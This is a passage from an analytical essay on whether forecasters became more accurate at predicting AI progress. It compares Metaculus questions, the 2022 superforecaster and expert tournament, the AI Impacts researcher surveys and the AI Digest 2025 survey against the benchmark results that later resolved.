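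Prieto offered that reading himself and then doubted it. Some of the other measures have little to do with AI. One set of questions was about the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations and in some cases have no graphics chips. The number of new papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of a field. Most of the forecasts also came due before ChatGPT and GPT-4 or very soon after, so they provide little evidence of how the crowd has forecast since then.

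The forecasts were not very accurate. Their average log score was 0.701, on a scale where a flat curve scores zero and higher is better. The average for all resolved numerical questions on Metaculus was 2.17. If the scores use natural logarithms, the forecast curve was typically about twice as high as a flat curve at the true answer, compared with almost nine times as high for all resolved numerical questions. About 30% of the forecasts did worse than the flat curve.

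Part of that gap may come from how the questions were written. The flat curve covers whatever range the question writer allows, so it is easy to beat when that range is needlessly wide. The numerical AI forecasts had also looked good on Metaculus' CRPS, but the log score penalizes confident misses more heavily, and Prieto was scoring the extremized forecast. The same crowd could therefore have earned both his low average and Metaculus' respectable one by being right about the general region of the answer but too sure of the details.

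The pattern of misses fits this. When a forecast was too high, the result was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. With well-calibrated intervals, it would be four times as likely to fall between the 10th and the 50th. Prieto looked for cases in which a paper published just before the deadline had upset a good forecast, as Minerva did to Hypermind's. He didn't think this explained any of the biggest surprises.

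He also found that forecasts made about two years ahead scored no worse than those made less than a year ahead, and that scores were no better on questions with more forecasters. But every question had between 25 and 100 forecasters, and adding more people beyond 25 probably helps little.

### An earlier tournament with better scores

Metaculus ran an earlier series of AI questions in late 2019 and early 2020, in a separate part of the site, for a group of its top forecasters and AI safety experts. Of the 34 questions that had resolved, 23 were yes-no and 11 were numerical. Prieto found an average log score of 1.766 on the numerical questions, far above the later tournament's 0.701. He found no bias, and very weak evidence that the forecasters had been too cautious on the yes-no questions.

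These two tournaments are the closest thing Metaculus has to successive forecasting rounds on AI, and forecasters did worse in the second. Luck does not easily explain the gap of more than 1 between the average scores. If the earlier scores varied as much as the later ones, an average of 11 scores would have a standard error of about 0.4. But the two groups were chosen differently and answered different questions. A small group of strong forecasters may have outperformed a larger, less selective one, or the earlier questions may have been easier.

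The verdict for Metaculus is "no measurable change". The 2021 analysis suggested that the crowd expected too much progress, while Prieto found that it had expected too little on benchmarks. But the 2021 questions were mostly about whether developments would happen within a few months, while the questions in the tournament Prieto analysed were about quantities. The analysts also scored the forecasts at different times: a quarter of the way through the period a question was open in 2021, over the whole period in Metaculus's reply, and at closing time in Prieto's analysis. Forecasting usually gets easier as the deadline approaches, so even a large difference between these scores would not show that the crowd had become better at it.

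Unresolved questions could also make the measured bias wrong in either direction, if questions about fast-moving benchmarks are harder or easier to settle than others. In 2021 someone who had written many overdue AI questions promised to settle up to 40 of them within weeks, which would have enlarged the first analysis by more than half. Eighteen months later he had not done so. Prieto's analysis left out 42 of 111 questions, some because their deadlines had not arrived.

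### No published scores since 2023

Nobody appears to have published a calibration analysis of Metaculus's AI questions since Prieto's. The existing scores therefore stop close to when first-generation chatbots became widely used, and they don't show whether the crowd's underestimates on benchmarks continued, shrank or became overestimates.

Metaculus has questions that would allow such an analysis. In June 2026 it listed a group of questions on the highest scores AI systems would reach on several benchmarks before September, which had 143 forecasters, and another on a general index of model quality at the end of August, which had 109. An analyst could compare these forecasts with those on similar questions from earlier years and with a trend extrapolation, which none of the four analyses used as a baseline.

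Prediction markets, where people trade on outcomes instead of stating probabilities, do not provide the missing evidence. Manifold, a market that uses play money, has many questions about AI, but there seems to be no published calibration study of them as a group. The result of a single market cannot replace such a study. In March 2025, for example, traders in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* put the chance at 29%. At 29%, "no" was already the likelier outcome, so a "no" would provide almost no evidence about whether the estimate was good.

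### The moving dates for general AI

Metaculus' best-known AI forecasts have no results yet. They concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as people can. In *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, Anthony (2020) asked when a modest version would arrive. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) followed that August with stricter conditions. Both require one unified system to pass every test on a list. The stricter question's tests include a two-hour conversation, with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the system as a machine. It also requires general robotic skills.

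The community medians have changed a lot. The earlier figures in this table come partly from The Decoder, a technology news site, and from Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023). The figures from August 2025 onward come from copies of Metaculus' own pages that are dated or can be dated.

| When recorded | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2051 | About 2070 |
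| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| March 2023 | Mid-2025 | About 2033 |
| About July 2023 | January 2026 | No figure |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| Later in 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Most of the change came before the spring of 2023. In the five months that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the median date for the stricter question moved seven years earlier. After that, the dates moved both earlier and later. An undated copy of the stricter question has a median of April 2030, more than two years earlier than the August 2025 median. The copy has too few forecasters to be from August 2025 or later.

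These changes show that forecasters updated, but not yet that their forecasts became more accurate. For weakly general AI, the passage of time is enough to explain why forecasts made in 2025 and 2026 gave later dates, without a loss of confidence or a correction of the rush in 2023. In August 2025 the Metaculus crowd gave a 25% chance of arrival by January 9, 2026, 50% by April 2027 and 75% by June 2030. Interpolating between those dates puts about a third of the probability before late June 2026. The system had not arrived by then, so the new median should be the date that splits the remaining two-thirds in half, which is where the old curve reached about 67%. That date is in late 2028 or 2029, depending on how one draws the curve between the known points.

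The actual median in June 2026 was June 2028. The crowd had moved its date 14 months later, which is less than its earlier forecast implied if the system had not appeared by June 2026. If anything, the crowd had become slightly more confident of an early arrival, though its membership had partly changed, so this may not be true of individual forecasters. The shift is consistent with the rule that forecasters should not be able to predict their next revision, because in August 2025 they could not know whether the date would slip a little or the system would appear and end the question.

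The same effect explains why the median forecast stayed a similar length of time away. In every dated copy from March 2023 to June 2026, the median put weakly general AI about one and a half to two and a half years away. In the latest copy from Metaculus, however, the forecast date moved earlier, by more than nine months for weakly general AI and by more than two years for the stricter question.

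Two of the medians in the table, mid-2025 and January 2026, have passed while the question remained open. This is weak evidence that the 2023 crowd was too optimistic. A sound median has an even chance of being too early, and the two forecasts, made a few months apart about the same event, amount to one observation. The question may also remain open because of its resolution conditions. One trader on Manifold bet against weak AGI, citing the requirements for a single unified system and for skill at *Montezuma's Revenge*, an old video game. A developer with a capable model has little reason to test it on that game, so the crowd also has to forecast whether someone will.

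Markets and the Metaculus community have largely agreed on these dates. Manifold's 29% for the end of 2025 was close to the 25% chance that the Metaculus community gave in July 2025 of arrival by December 28. In April 2026, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the stricter Metaculus question, had an expected year of 2036, about three years later than the Metaculus median. But an expected year is an average, and a small chance of a date late in the century raises an average much more than a median, so traders and forecasters may have held nearly the same view.

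## The 2022 tournament of superforecasters and domain experts

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 89 superforecasters and 80 domain experts forecast the same questions repeatedly, first alone and then in teams. This made it better suited than Metaculus to showing whether particular people changed their minds, because the Metaculus crowd constantly gains and loses members. The 172 questions covered AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change, with deadlines from a couple of years away to the end of the century. The organizers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether people who are accurate about the near future hold distinctive views about the distant future.

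### How the tournament worked

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants began by forecasting alone. Superforecasters then joined online groups of other superforecasters, and experts joined groups of other experts. Later the organizers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group. Participants debated again and resubmitted their individual forecasts. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

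Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the organizers rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for good written explanations. For questions that nobody can check for decades, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting what other forecasters will say. This method encourages careful thought, but it can't penalize an error that everyone shares.

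Only 32 of the 80 experts specialized in AI. The rest worked on nuclear weapons, biological risks, climate or long-run risks in general. The organizers recruited the experts through research labs, university departments, blogs and Twitter. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts' forecasts may therefore differ from those of AI researchers in general.

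About 51% of the experts dropped out during the tournament, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the experts' median changed between stages, one reason may be that some of them had left.

### MATH before and after Minerva

Participants revised their forecasts for the MATH benchmark during the tournament, typically entering their first in July 2022 and their last in October. Minerva had already raised the record to 50.3% on June 30. The superforecasters nevertheless started with a 95th percentile of 55% for 2024, which left a 5% chance that the record would rise by more than about five points in roughly two and a half years.

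Steinhardt, who ran the Hypermind contest, blamed this low figure on the superforecasters' failure to predict Minerva, though he acknowledged that some may have run out of time to revise their forecasts. The AI experts started much higher, perhaps just because they had heard about Minerva before their first forecasts were due.

By October the superforecasters had raised their forecasts substantially. At least one participant cited the Hypermind contest as a warning not to underestimate progress. Steinhardt's later comparison with Metaculus gives a rough measure of the change. In August 2023 the Metaculus median for MATH in 2024 was 88.9%. Metaculus forecasters gave about a 25% chance that the score would exceed the superforecasters' final 95th percentile, and about a 15% chance that it would exceed the experts' 95th percentile, which was a score of 95%. The superforecasters' final 95th percentile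 must therefore have been between 88.9% and 95%, at least 34 points higher than in July.

The final forecasts were still too low. Barnett's Metaculus question about the best MATH score by January 1, 2025, resolved at 94.8%. The experts' final median was 80%, almost 15 points below the result, and the superforecasters' median was lower still. The result was at the edge of the experts' 90% interval and probably just outside the superforecasters'.

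Much of the revision required no special insight, because anyone who learned that a system had already scored 50.3% could see that 55% was too low a ceiling. Extending the record's past rate of increase gives 100% before the end of 2023. As a forecast for 2024, that would have been only about five points too high, and closer than either group's median. But forecasters had good reason to distrust a trend that rested on Minerva's single jump.

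The superforecasters' final forecast for MMLU also looked low within a year. In August 2023 the Metaculus crowd gave even odds that the 2024 score would be above the superforecasters' 95th percentile, which implies that this percentile was a score of about 90%. GPT-4 had already scored within four points of that.

### When discussion may have made forecasts worse

Participants also forecast the cost of the most expensive training run, the computation that produces an AI model. The experts' initial forecasts were much higher than the superforecasters'. After discussion, the experts lowered theirs and the superforecasters raised theirs by a smaller amount. Participants who favored low figures argued that costs had been stable at about $10 million for several years, that faster growth could not last, and that cheaper computing would offset the larger size of future models.

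*XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* reports that the median forecast of spending in 2024 was $35 million among superforecasters and $60 million among experts. Epoch, a research group that tracks the resources used in AI, estimated that spending had reached $60 million in 2023. If that estimate is right, the experts' forecast implied no growth from 2023 to 2024, and the superforecasters' forecast implied a steep fall.

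For 2030, both groups expected the most expensive training run to cost about $100 million to $180 million. A 2023 post on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, called this a massive underestimate and predicted that the largest run would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025. Even much slower growth would make the forecasts too low. Epoch assumed in its model that spending would grow by at least 34% a year, and at that rate spending of $60 million in 2023 would reach about $465 million in 2030. The 2030 question has not resolved, so the forecasts can't yet be compared with the actual cost, only with an extrapolation.

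The superforecasters revised their MATH forecasts after a result was published. The experts seem to have revised their forecasts of training costs mainly because other people, who were probably less accurate, disagreed with them. Forecasters in mixed teams can come to agree more without becoming more accurate.

### Little agreement about the long run

Experts moved unusually far toward the superforecasters on the training-cost question. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports large disagreements and minimal convergence of beliefs across the tournament.

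For one question, participants estimated when a single AI system would pass a list of tests stricter than those in Metaculus' question on weakly general AI but looser than those in its question on general AI. The median estimate was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among AI experts. Hadshar reports that during the tournament, the standard deviation of individual estimates fell by 38% among superforecasters and rose by 35% among AI experts.

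The superforecasters had thus moved closer to one another, though not necessarily to the right date. The experts' figure is hard to interpret because only nine answered. Only five AI experts answered another question, about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Their standard deviation roughly tripled, but a single expert changing their mind could have caused that.

Some participants later said fatigue had limited the debate. Superforecasters and experts had been working for months by the time they met, and the rules no longer required them to post in the forums. Other participants thought written comment threads were a poor way to resolve such complicated disagreements.

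### The first results

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published its analysis of the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than domain experts. The table gives the probability each group assigned to each actual outcome. QuALITY is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about long passages, and the International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly competition for high school students.

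| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the three benchmarks, these are most naturally read as the probabilities of a score at least as high as the actual one. On that reading, the results fell at about the 91st, 93rd and 80th percentiles of the superforecasters' distributions. All three were inside a 90% interval, unlike most results on the language benchmarks that the Hypermind crowd forecast. The superforecasters' main problem on these questions was therefore a bias toward low scores, since they had allowed for high scores but thought them unlikely.

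If the superforecasters' distributions had been sound and the questions independent, all three results would have landed in the top fifth about one time in 125. The questions weren't independent, so the evidence of bias is weaker than that figure suggests. In the experts' distributions, the results fell at about the 79th, 75th and 57th percentiles. All three are above the median, but that could easily be luck, so the benchmark results alone don't establish that the experts were biased.

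The MATH probabilities are higher than the groups' final 95th percentiles would suggest. If the experts' 95th percentile was 95%, they should have put the chance of a score of 94.8% or more at just over 5%, not 21.4%. The Institute may have averaged individual probabilities, in which case a few very high forecasts could have pulled the average well above what a typical expert believed. Or the tournament may have settled the question on a lower score than the one Metaculus accepted.

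The Olympiad forecast was the worst miss. Superforecasters had given the outcome about a 1-in-43 chance. But the question asked for a date, so, like Metaculus' date questions, it could resolve by 2025 only if the event came early. The benchmark questions had fixed deadlines, so they avoid this problem. Lifland also expected a long wait, with a median date of 2033 for a gold medal even after Minerva.

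### Climate technology and overall accuracy

The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

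General pessimism about technology can't explain errors in both directions. In these examples, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, so their forecasts were closer to the results on AI but further from them on climate. Which group looks better at forecasting might therefore depend on whether someone scores only the AI questions or only these two climate questions.

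Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions when the Institute scored experts on questions in their own fields. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which luck could easily explain. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

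Typical individuals in the tournament failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. Combining forecasts by taking the participants' median raised accuracy by about one standard deviation compared with individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that the combined forecasts beat the no-change algorithm, but none that they beat trend extrapolation.

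The algorithms did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Scores on MATH rose quickly, and a no-change forecast made after Minerva would have been 44.5 points too low, about three times the error of the experts' median. The overall comparison therefore doesn't mean that people should have expected AI to stop improving, but it is harder to credit the participants' general accuracy to their judgment when a simple formula did as well.

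The Institute also compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100 and found that every correlation was close to zero. The participants most worried about AI had made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, so short-term questions could do little to distinguish them from everyone else.

Neither the lack of a correlation nor the superforecasters' poor result on the AI benchmarks shows whether their low estimates of AI risk or the experts' high ones were correct. The accuracy score also covered several subjects besides AI. A score based only on AI questions might show a stronger correlation, but it would rest on very few outcomes.

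### Two stages but only one round

Participants forecast the same outcomes in July and October, so an easier set of questions can't explain an improvement, as it could between successive forecasting rounds. However, they revised their forecasts before any of these questions had resolved, so the tournament can show how they responded to news and to each other's arguments but not whether they learned from being scored. The tournament closed on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and participants have not updated their forecasts since.

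None of the four verdicts applies to the tournament as a whole, because its questions weren't repeated in a later round. Within a few months, the superforecasters corrected part of their initial error on MATH, while the experts probably increased their error on training costs. We can't tell from these two selected questions whether revision usually helped, especially since participants dropping out may have affected the training-cost result.

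The organizers did ask more questions after the tournament, from November 2022 to February 2023, without rewards or discussion. The answers show that comparisons between rounds can be unreliable when the wording or setting changes. One question asked for the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, and another asked the same for 2100. The probability for 2100 should be at least as high, since that period includes the years up to 2070. Yet Hadshar reports that the AI experts' median was 15% for 2070 and 5% for 2100. The 2070 question had introduced such growth as a definition of "transformative AI", which may have made respondents think about it differently. If the organizers had asked the two questions in different years, they could easily have mistaken this difference for a change of opinion.

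More results will come in 2030, but some will give little evidence of who forecast better. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by then, and AI experts gave 9%. Both groups will have been close to right if he does not (with Brier scores of 0.0001 and 0.0081) and badly wrong if he does, though the experts somewhat less so.

The Institute's later panel is roughly comparable to the tournament. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that superforecasters on that panel again underestimated AI progress by more than experts did. Their poor showing in the tournament is therefore less likely to have been peculiar to 2022. To find out whether any of them had improved, the Institute would have to compare the errors that the same people made in each round.

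## Surveys of AI researchers repeated since 2016

Surveys reach far more AI researchers than the 2022 tournament did, although each respondent spends only about 15 minutes on the questions. The longest-running is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, led it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The questions have stayed almost the same, but AI Impacts invites a new group of researchers each time, so the results show only the net change in forecasts between rounds.

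### Who takes part

AI Impacts invites every researcher it can reach who has recently published at certain venues. In 2016 and 2022 these were NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine learning conferences. In 2023 it added three conferences and a journal. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes several precautions against attracting mainly people with strong views. For example, the 2023 invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts pays respondents, typically $50 each.

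Response rates have fallen with each round, from 21% in 2016 to about 17% in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. In 2023, people who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely than average to respond, and those who responded expected advanced AI earlier than other respondents. Full participation might therefore have produced slightly earlier dates.

AI Impacts collected the fourth round's answers in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. Its own notice, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, gives few figures, so those used here come from a press report on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies. It analyzed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The sample probably contains too few researchers from the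 leading AI companies, which now publish less at the six venues.

### How the answers become one date

The main question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Grace, Julia Fabienne Sandkühler and colleagues, defines this as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The definition excludes tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and considers only whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would use them for it.

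AI Impacts randomly gives each respondent one of two question formats. Some name the years by which they expect the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Others give the chance that HLMI will exist within each of three set periods. Either way, each person supplies three points on a curve of probability against time.

The analysts then fit a gamma distribution to each person's three points. This is a family of curves that start at zero and can have a long tail to the right, which suits a question about waiting times. A gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually can't pass exactly through all three points. It also reaches 100% eventually, so it cannot represent the view that HLMI may never arrive. If Fᵢ(t) is the probability that person i's fitted curve gives to HLMI by year t, the combined forecast of n people is the plain average:

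F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

The published date is the year when F(t), the combined probability of HLMI by year t, reaches 50%. It may differ from the date a typical researcher would choose. If half the respondents give an 80% chance of HLMI by 2045 and the other half give 10%, the combined forecast is 45%, although no respondent gave a probability near that. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that fitting curves to the responses and averaging them both require judgment. Published figures for the same round sometimes differ by a year, such as 2059 and 2060 for the 2022 round.

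### Two wordings, decades apart

AI Impacts also asks some respondents when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. It calls this full automation of labor. The table shows when the combined forecast for each question reaches a 50% probability.

| Round | Respondents | HLMI | Years until HLMI | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
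| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

(The 2016 figure for full automation comes from the background text of a prediction-market question, *Will the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI estimate 50% chance*, which cites an appendix to the 2023 paper.)

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. Full automation should therefore be possible no later than HLMI, but respondents in the 2024 round forecast it 56 years later. That gap is almost three times the 19 years by which the forecast date for HLMI moved over all four rounds. Respondents received questions at random, so a difference between the groups is unlikely to explain the gap. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey do not know why it is so large, though they think the definitions and wording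 may contribute.

From 2016 to 2022 the date for HLMI moved one year earlier, while the date for full automation moved 26 years later. Both dates then moved much earlier in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and earlier again in 2024, so the recent shift appears under both wordings. But neither date is reliable as a forecast. Even the earlier one, 2042, was about a decade after the date that Metaculus users gave in 2025 for their stricter version of general AI.

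None of these forecasts has resolved. Even the end of 2027 will test them very little, because the combined forecast in the 2023 round gave HLMI only a 10% chance of arriving by then. (In the previous round the 10% date was 2029.)

### New respondents or changed minds

The largest change in the forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), from 2060 to 2047, came in the year AI Impacts expanded its list from two venues to six. Researchers may have changed their minds after ChatGPT, or authors at the four new venues may already have expected HLMI earlier. AI Impacts notes that answers about the risk of human extinction stayed similar when the pool grew. This is reassuring about the sample in general, but the HLMI dates changed a great deal that year, so the extinction answers can't show how much of that change came from new respondents.

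The move from 2047 to 2042 is easier to interpret because AI Impacts recruited from the same six venues both times. However, the second time it invited researchers who had published there in a different year, and a smaller share of them replied. If researchers who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join companies that rarely publish, the survey will reach fewer of them over time and may understate how far opinion has moved.

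*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a late-2019 survey by another team that included a small panel of people who had also answered in 2016. The panel's date for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076. The change was not statistically significant, probably because the panel was so small. The full 2019 sample gave 2060, close to the 2016 result, so comparing the full samples would not have revealed this possible shift.

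### Tasks with known outcomes

Grace and her colleagues also ask about narrower tasks, many of which AI systems have since done. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the first round, covers 32 of them. The table lists seven, with the year by which the combined 2016 forecast gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do each one.

| Task | 2016 forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
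| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | July 2019, disputed |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing store employee | 2022 | Not achieved by 2022 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time, using video of the screen | 2022 | Nearly achieved in October 2019 |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | Between 2021 and 2024 |
| Beat professional game testers at all Atari games | 2025 | March 2020, on 57 games |
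| Write a high school history essay that would get high marks | 2026 | March 2023, disputed |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | November 2025, disputed |

Most of these outcomes depend on how strictly one reads the task. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) reported that Pluribus had beaten top professionals in six-player games. Pluribus did not play in the World Series, where the tournament format rewards somewhat different tactics. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II* (Vinyals et al., 2019) reported that DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of players. But AlphaStar received game data through a special interface instead of watching the screen, and ranking in the top 0.2% is not the same as beating the best players half the time.

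*Agent57* (Badia et al., 2020) reported scores above a human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari test set, five years earlier than forecast. But the forecast question covered all Atari games, of which there are hundreds.

The essay result is based on OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), in which GPT-4 received the top grade on a US history exam for high school students that includes essays. The survey question also required the essay to pass plagiarism detectors. GPT-4 can write an essay without copying an existing one, but teachers now also use software that looks for AI-written text, which the 2016 respondents probably did not have in mind.

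The Putnam forecast had by far the largest error, about 25 years. Shao and colleagues (2025) reported in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that their model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 competition, where the best human score was 90. The problems had been public for almost a year by then, and the model used far more computation than a single attempt requires. Even if these caveats disqualify the result, the forecast would be accurate only if AI systems needed another 25 years to meet the stricter standard.

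Robots missed the date by which the 2016 respondents expected them to fold laundry. *SpeedFolding* (Avigal et al., 2022) reported that a research robot had set a speed record by folding 30 to 40 garments an hour, while a store employee can fold a shirt in well under a minute. The respondents had expected robots to fold laundry 28 years before AI could match the best Putnam entrants, but AI reached that level in mathematics earlier than they forecast.

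### Whether the 2016 forecasts were biased

Six of these seven tasks were done early or roughly on time, but a list of achievements favors tasks done early. Patrick Levermore avoided this problem in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023) by judging all 32 tasks. By his reading, the researchers had expected nine to be feasible by early 2023, and ten were. Their Brier score was 0.21. He found that the score would have been worse if they had been generally more pessimistic or more optimistic, rising to 0.26 with all their waiting times multiplied by 1.5 and to 0.29 with them divided by 1.5.

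This is good evidence that the 2016 respondents' forecasts were not strongly biased for the first six and a half years. But it depends on one person's judgments about loosely worded tasks, made just before GPT-4 appeared. The essay and Putnam results came later, so the forecasts may have been sound in the short run but too slow further out. AI Impacts also notes that individual answers differ so widely that most must be fairly inaccurate, though the combined forecast can still be good if the errors cancel out.

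### What later rounds did with the same tasks

For the Python task, the 50% date was 2024 in the first round (2016), about 2027 in the second (2022) and 2025 in the third. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, published in 2021, reported that OpenAI's Codex solved 28.8% of a set of short Python problems on its first try. 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, judged in 2025 that AI might have met the survey's condition by 2023 and definitely had by 2024. Whichever year is right, the 2022 forecast was less accurate than the 2016 one.

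Respondents may have given such late dates because the question required the system to work only from a definition of a sorted list and a few examples of lists being sorted. Codex had been trained on a huge amount of existing code, which almost certainly included many sorting programs, so a strict reader could say that it was recalling the answer. If the 2022 and 2023 respondents read the question that strictly, their late dates don't show that they were unaware of what AI could do. Another possible explanation is that many of them had not tried the new coding systems.

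Forecasts for other tasks changed by very different amounts between 2016 and 2023. The date for AI producing a song indistinguishable from a new one by a particular artist stayed at about 2027. The date for writing a bestselling work of fiction moved from 2049 to about 2030, based on the seven-year wait that IT Brew (2024) reports. The date for proving theorems worthy of top mathematics journals moved from about 2060 to 2045, based on the 22-year wait that VentureBeat reports for the 2023 round. The two longest forecasts moved most. If the Putnam result is any guide, the mathematics forecast moved in the right direction, but a contest with known answers is different from research.

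For most tasks, the survey does not have two rounds of resolved forecasts to compare. An AI system had often done a version of the task before the next group of researchers answered, and AI Impacts made minor edits to some task descriptions between rounds. The verdict is "no measurable change". Levermore's analysis found no clear bias in the 2016 forecasts that later respondents could have corrected, and across the three forecasts for Python, accuracy fell and then partly recovered. The 2023 round will provide a better test by 2028, when its forecasts come due for several new tasks, including downloading and fine-tuning a language model without human help.

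## The AI Digest surveys for 2025 and 2026

In December 2024, while AI Impacts was collecting answers for its fourth survey of researchers, the website AI Digest invited anyone to forecast AI progress over the coming year. AI Digest, which publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI, designed the survey with the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. All 11 questions had a deadline of December 31, 2025, and ten have resolved. The organizers opened a second round after publishing the results of the first, so respondents could see the crowd's errors before forecasting again.

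### Who answered

Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) report in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that 421 people responded to the survey between November 30, 2024, and January 20, 2025. Every question was optional, and only 317 people answered the one on revenue. Most respondents had heard of the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X.

Epoch AI, which analyzed the results with the organizers, describes the respondents as fairly junior. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, but only about one in seven had more than five years of it. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Three-quarters gave at least a 10% chance that its effects would be extremely bad, such as human extinction.

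The researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey that month gave a combined date of 2042. AI Digest's definition was easier to meet because it covered only cognitive tasks, but that probably doesn't explain a 12-year gap. AI Digest's respondents had chosen to take part, and many of them already expected rapid progress. Their forecasts therefore show how well people with that outlook predicted 2025, but are weak evidence about AI researchers or the public.

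Several well-known forecasters took part, including Ajeya Cotra, who came third. Eli Lifland, the former Hypermind competitor, chose the scoring method and decided how each question resolved, so he kept his name off the leaderboard.

### Five benchmarks

The organizers chose benchmarks related to AI research and development, because they wanted to track whether AI systems might soon automate that work.

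| Benchmark | What it contains | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Seven open-ended machine learning problems, such as fine-tuning a small language model | 0.60 | 1.10 | 1.13 | +0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 real issues from Python software projects | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 |
| Cybench | 40 hacking problems from professional competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20.0 |
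| OSWorld | Several hundred simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 |
| FrontierMath | Several hundred extremely hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 |

(RE-Bench has its own scale, on which 0 is the score of the code supplied at the start and 1 is the score of an expert's solution. Scores above 1 are possible.)

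The median respondent was very close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on Cybench and OSWorld, and too high on SWE-bench Verified. On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the average signed error was about 6.5 points. Four of the five results were above the median forecast, but at least four would be above it nearly 20% of the time even if the forecasts were unbiased, so there is no clear bias. The worst miss was much smaller than the Hypermind crowd's first miss on MATH.

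Two of the results are less certain than they appear in the table. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.13 on METR's RE-Bench, but on only five of its seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if anyone had tested them. OSWorld's maintainers rewrote most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth rely on live data from the web, so scores from different months are hard to compare. Epoch AI also corrected the best OSWorld score from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the forecasters' error.

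### How o3 changed the starting point

About three weeks after the survey opened, OpenAI announced a new reasoning model, o3, and reported a score of about 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous record was 2%. Of the 413 people on the leaderboard, 138 had forecast before the announcement and 275 after it.

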